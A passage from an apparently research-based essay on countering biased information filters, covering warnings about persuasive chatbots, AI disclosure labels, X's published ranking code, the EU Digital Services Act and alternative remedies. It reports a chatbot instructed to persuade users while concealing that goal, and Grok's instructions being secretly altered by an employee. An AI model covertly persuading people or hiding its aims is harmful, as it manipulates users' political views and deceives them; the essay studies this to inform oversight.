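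Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, a warning that named the model's side reduced the change by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly more than the 3.2 points for a general warning. With 1,216 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the warnings. People may also have learned little from the specific warning, since the model usually argued against their stated opinion and they could have worked out its side after a message or two. The specific warning might help more with an assistant that sounds neutral but leaves things out, but the experiments did not test that.

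The content of a disclosure does matter in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of label on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The label had no measurable effect, probably because at least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they were talking to an AI. Another group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included orders to persuade them and to conceal that goal. This roughly halved the chatbot's effect but did not eliminate it.

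Findings on search-result alerts are similar. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the earlier search experiment with 3,600 people, using results about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the two main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Some participants saw a banner with a warning that the ranking favoured one candidate. Others saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

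| Disclosure | Effect without it | Effect with it | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label identifying the chatbot as an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | All of it |
| Label plus the chatbot's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Warning about selective persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) | Varied by topic | Varied by topic | 52% |
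| Banner above biased search results (Epstein and colleagues) | 39.0% VMP | 22.1% VMP | 57% |
| Banner plus a mark on each result (Epstein and colleagues) | 39.0% VMP | 13.8% VMP | 35% |

These experiments measured opinions and stated voting intentions immediately after a single session, and warnings may become less effective once people have seen them many times. If the results did carry over to votes, a filter whose effect was halved could still overturn a lead half as large, such as one point instead of two.

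People who noticed the bias without an alert were not protected from it. Among those who saw no alert, VMP was 68% for people who noticed the bias and 37% for everyone else. With the simple banner, it was lower for people who noticed the bias (17%) than for those who didn't (24%). Perhaps people who notice that a page is full of praise for one candidate, and have no reason to suspect the search engine, conclude that he is the better candidate. Few people noticed the bias without help, however, so the 68% is a rough figure.

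Labels can also change what people read. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) reports that labels showing each search result's stance led people to click on more varied results, especially when the ranking was biased. But this finding comes from a later analysis that excluded some participants, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on persuasion.

### Knowing that something is missing

Warnings leave much of the influence in place partly because people who know that information is missing still don't have it. The resident who saw three favourable studies of the flood barrier, and took them as typical, went from 50% to 89% confidence that the plan was sound. If a warning makes her discount half of that change, she ends at about 69%.

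| What the assistant left out | Justified confidence | Her confidence after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: only three studies exist | 89% | 69% |
| Three unfavourable studies | 50% | 69% |
| Six unfavourable studies | 11% | 69% |

She is wrong in every row, and in the top row the warning caused her error. No single discount suits all three cases, and she can't tell which case she is in. The assistant could help by saying how many studies it had found and linking to them all, but then it would no longer be withholding anything. It couldn't disclose unfavourable studies that its search tool never returned.

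The top row has a real counterpart. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT was told to stay truthful and tried to change their minds. Beforehand, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. This warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Of the participants who received it, 22% completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who didn't. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

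Democrats and Republicans in this experiment received opposite warnings about the same assistant, and the warnings worked on both groups. A politician who dislikes what an accurate assistant says about tax cuts could therefore make its answers less persuasive by calling it biased. The warnings also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots generally. Orchinik and Rand found no clear loss of trust from their warning, perhaps because it did not mention a party. They did not test whether it also made people resist a truthful correction.

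### Explaining individual results

Some platforms let users ask why they are seeing a post. In the town hall example, the company could truthfully tell the resident that she is seeing the meeting notice because she follows the council, without mentioning the weight on replies or the multiplier that pushed the angry post off her screen. Because the company chooses which facts about its ranking to mention, its explanation can be as selective as the feed. She also cannot ask about the angry post, because the button for asking is attached to posts she can see.

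Explanations may even be a way to steer people. According to Klenk's reconstruction, Wang argued this in 2022 about the FICO score, which more than 90% of American lenders use to judge borrowers. FICO publishes the kinds of data behind the score, so borrowers learn to pay on time and do other things that raise it. They gradually come to see these rules as natural and stop asking whether the score is fair. They also become more predictable, which benefits lenders. Wang considers the disclosure manipulative because it exploits a weakness in people who have much less power than the lenders.

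Klenk replies that following norms is an ordinary human trait, so it is odd to call it a weakness. Accepting rules uncritically also does harm even when nobody powerful benefits. He thinks Wang is right to worry, but that the manipulation lies in disclosing information without caring whether it gives people reasons. He leaves open whether publishing the factors affects borrowers as Wang describes. It probably has a similar effect on people who post for a living. Someone who learns that replies raise a post's rank has a good reason to write posts that provoke replies, and less reason to ask whether rewarding replies is sensible.

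Wang's argument belongs to a wider literature on the limits of openness. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, list ten:

- People who learn about a problem may have no power to change it.
- Disclosure can harm people, for example by exposing private information.
- An organisation can hide important facts by releasing too much.
- Debates about transparency can imply a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness.
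- Disclosure can leave individuals to find, interpret and act on information by themselves.
- It does not necessarily create trust.
- Professionals guard their expertise and decide what outsiders get to see.
- Seeing a system is different from understanding it.
- Some systems are too complex even for their builders to explain.
- A system can change after the disclosure.

Lack of power is the most serious of these for the resident. If she learns exactly how the feed works and dislikes it, she can usually only put up with it or leave, and leaving doesn't help the neighbours who still use it.

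### Publishing the code

X has gone further than other large platforms in publishing its ranking code. When the company, then called Twitter, first released the code in March 2023, Musk promised that anyone interested could determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the platform would probably show users. Later releases have filled some of the gaps.

| Release | What it contained | What was missing |
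|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code, with some weights in a separate file | The trained models, their data and the live settings |
| September 2025 | Updated code, including labels that X's language model Grok attaches to posts | The ranking models, Grok's instructions and the live settings |
| January 2026 | A rewritten system built around one large model | The weights on each reaction, the trained model and its data |
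| May 2026 | A small trained model that outsiders can run | The weights on each reaction |
| August 2026 | The weights, filters and model configuration | Any way to confirm that X runs the same code |

Researchers were unimpressed by the early releases. *Twitter's Transparency Theater*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, pointed out that Twitter had published incomplete code while shutting down the service academics used to collect its data. In January 2026, Musk promised to release all the code and update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). However, readers could see that a reply raised a post's score but not by how much, according to Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers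 say* (2026).

The most thorough examination is *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which covers the September 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines. They found 13 dead ends, where code that runs depends on something X had not published. For instance, all 30 weights in the formula for scoring posts were set to zero. With those values all posts would score the same, so X must set the real ones elsewhere. Most of the weights could take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. An auditor reading code like this for the town hall feed would learn that a multiplier existed, but not that somebody had set it to 0.25.

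The releases were still useful. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of people who paid for a blue checkmark by 4 in their followers' feeds and by 2 in other people's. This is clear evidence that the company had built a system for selling reach, which nobody could have established as firmly by watching feeds. Such evidence can go out of date quickly. By 2025 the multipliers no longer ran, and the ranking model instead received the author's checkmark as one of its inputs. The release did not include the trained model, so readers cannot tell from it whether the checkmark now helps a post a lot, a little or not at all.

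Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok can label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and they found nothing in the release to contradict this. However, the code can also count how many posts of each kind a user receives and record the totals with her user ID. This feature is off by default, and outsiders can't see whether X has turned it on. If it has, the company holds the figures on political exposure that outside auditors spend months trying to estimate.

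Grok also assigns labels such as "low quality" and "slop", which the release does not define either. The labels' names are weak evidence of what they cover. As an example, Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Muse, an AI agent made by Meta, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

The August 2026 release is much better. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before, with the weights included and a ranker that outsiders can run. Bekavac and Mayer's audit does not cover this release. Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs what it publishes, but researchers could now test this by using histories and feeds donated by volunteers to check whether the published ranker puts the same posts on top. A large mismatch would need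 explaining, though it would not reveal any hidden rule.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* argues that the risk of people gaming an algorithm does not in principle justify secrecy, since platforms can detect gaming and design rankings that resist it. It adds that platforms change their weights often, so a published list of weights is useful only if someone keeps it up to date.

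### Access for researchers and regulators

The European Union's Digital Services Act does not depend on a company's goodwill. Four of its articles bear directly on ranking:

- Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language.
- Article 34 requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, including risks to elections and public debate.
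- Article 38 requires these large services to offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling the user.
- Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender system works, and gives vetted researchers access to non-public data that they need to study the risks.

Article 27 gives users general explanations, which have the same weaknesses as other explanations. Under Article 34, companies assess themselves, so the result depends on what they look for. Article 38 lets users opt out of the algorithm, although switching it off on X did not undo its effect on people's views. Article 40 is the most promising because it gives access to the company's own data, and a regulator can demand a change that protects every user, including those unaware of the problem.

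In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was the design of the blue checkmark, which looked like a sign of verified identity although anyone could buy it. The other two concerned X's public record of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The fine shows that the EU will enforce its transparency rules, but none of the breaches concerned ranking, so it is not evidence either way about whether X's ranking favours a party.

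The scope of Article 40 remains unclear in late 2026. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the Act does not mention source code, though nothing in Article 40 excludes it, and that X published its code voluntarily. They expect researchers to get more chances to examine code as data requests become more common. Based on their audit, those researchers could request specific data, such as the live values of the 30 weights, a sample of Grok's labels, and the ranking model's scores for the same post with and without a checkmark.

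Access of this kind can also address companies' objections about gaming and trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg recommend giving different audiences different information in stages. The public might see how much a feed amplifies each party, while only vetted researchers see the exact weights. If there were a large gap between groups, the company would have to disclose more unless it could justify keeping the rest secret.

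A regulator who can see a bias may still be unable to correct it. If she learns that a feed shows one party's posts 5% more often than a chronological feed would, she has to decide whether that is wrong. This brings back the question of which baseline to use, which the argument for transparency seemed to avoid. She also has to act in time. The Google Shopping case took nearly 14 years, and an election campaign lasts weeks. Disclosure after the vote may lead to a penalty, but people will already have voted without the information.

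### Where transparency has worked

Transparency worked quickly against Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump because the instruction was one readable sentence that anyone could look up. In the Google Shopping case, Google's rivals had the evidence and the motive to complain. When a bias is spread across millions of learned connections in a ranking model, there is no single sentence to look up, and the people it affects may never notice a loss.

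Disclosure can also be a deterrent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the Britons who read the chatbot's instructions rated the methods of the campaign behind it as less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties against the campaign, than those who saw only the AI label. A campaign that expects its instructions to become public therefore has a reason not to write them. Deterrence avoids the weakest step in the argument because it doesn't require voters to correct for anything. It does require honest disclosure, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a chatbot's operator could misreport its purpose, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

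### Remedies that change the selection

Other remedies change what people see, or who decides it, instead of asking people to correct for it.

#### A choice of ranking systems

Platforms could let users pick a ranking or let outsiders supply one. Bluesky already does both. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe tools that help people build their own Bluesky feeds, and research on helping users put into words what they want a feed to do. If enough people used different rankings, no owner could apply one rule to everybody.

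Most people probably won't choose a different feed, even when they can. About three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment were using the default algorithm, though they could switch with one tap. People who do choose may pick a ranking that favors their side. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy material than the algorithmic one. The person who makes a custom feed may also have motives as obscure as the platform's. No study has tested whether a choice of feeds improves a collective decision.

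#### Limits on owners

A law could forbid owners from manually promoting or demoting particular accounts or parties, and require two people to approve and log any change to live settings. The approval rule might have stopped the xAI employee who acted alone in altering Grok's instructions. An owner could order staff to ignore an internal rule, so the ban would need outside enforcement. These rules would delay emergency changes, when a platform may want to adjust its ranking within hours, and would deny platform owners some of the freedom that newspaper owners have always had. They also would not correct a skew that comes from a training objective.

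A stricter rule would require search engines to treat candidates equally. In the search experiments by Epstein and colleagues, only a ranking that alternated between pages favouring Cameron and pages favouring Miliband prevented the effect altogether. They compare this to an equal-time rule and suggest that election results on search engines might need regulation. Alternating was easy with two candidates and 30 pages that raters had already scored, but in an election with 15 parties, somebody would have to classify every page, decide the order of the parties, and put weak pages ahead of strong ones to keep the count even.

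Companies could also face legal liability for what they design. American law protects platforms from being treated as the publishers of their users' posts, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether this protection covers algorithmic recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer argue that evidence from code could matter here because it can distinguish harm caused by users' posts from harm caused by a platform's own mechanisms, such as a boost for paying accounts.

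#### Permanent comparison groups

Twitter kept 1% of users on a chronological timeline, which made it possible to measure how its algorithm changed what everyone else saw. The company's own study found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. A law could require every large platform to keep a randomly chosen group on a chronological timeline and report the results by party.

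In a country with 50 million users, a 1% group contains 500,000 people. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate audit sizes, that is enough to detect a change of about 0.05 percentage points in a party's share of political posts. In a town with 10,000 users, a 1% group contains 100 people, which is only enough to detect a change of about 3 points. A platform would therefore need to put a much larger share of a small town's users in the group.

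Users don't need to understand anything for these groups to work, but somebody has to publish or inspect the results. The company loses some engagement, and people in the groups get a feed they might not have chosen. The groups also don't capture any effect that ranking has on what people write.

#### Several competing filters

Competition helps a majority when filters make different mistakes. In the earlier example, all voters shared one filter that misled them on a quarter of questions, and a large electorate was right only 75% of the time. Suppose instead that they divide equally among three filters, each of which misleads its users on a quarter of questions independently of the others. The majority is then right whenever at least two of the filters are helpful:

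0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84%

With five filters the figure is 90%. It falls back to 75% if one filter keeps 80% of the users, because the other users can't outvote them. It is also 75% if all the filters make the same mistakes.

There is some evidence that AI systems from different companies share biases. The Dutch authority tested chatbots from four companies, and together they favoured the same two parties. All six models in Hagar's experiment, from two companies, chose mostly left-leaning sources when they had no note about the user. Companies that train on similar text and aim for similar goals may produce similar errors, so a regulator who broke up a dominant platform could end up with several versions of one filter. A platform that withholds information would not necessarily lose out to competitors, as Google's test of removing news suggests. Researchers would also have to audit more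 systems if there were several smaller platforms.

#### Purpose-built voting guides

In elections, voters can avoid general-purpose filters by using a voting aid such as the Dutch StemWijzer. A voter whose answers match the farmers' party exactly should see that party at the top of the results, whereas the chatbots almost never ranked it first for such a voter. Comparing answers with party positions is also simple enough for a voter to check by hand.

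Somebody still has to choose the questions in a voting guide. If a voter agrees with party A on everything about housing and with party B on everything about climate, a guide with six questions on housing and four on climate recommends A, and one with the numbers reversed recommends B. Letting voters mark the subjects they care about reduces this problem. The guide also has to attract users, and people who come across news only by chance are unlikely to look for one.

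The main cost is labour. Iceland's expert archive left many questions unanswered because nobody had kept it up to date. An American county would have to pay someone to put the same questions to every candidate in the minor races that the press barely covers, chase the ones who didn't reply, and do it again at the next election.
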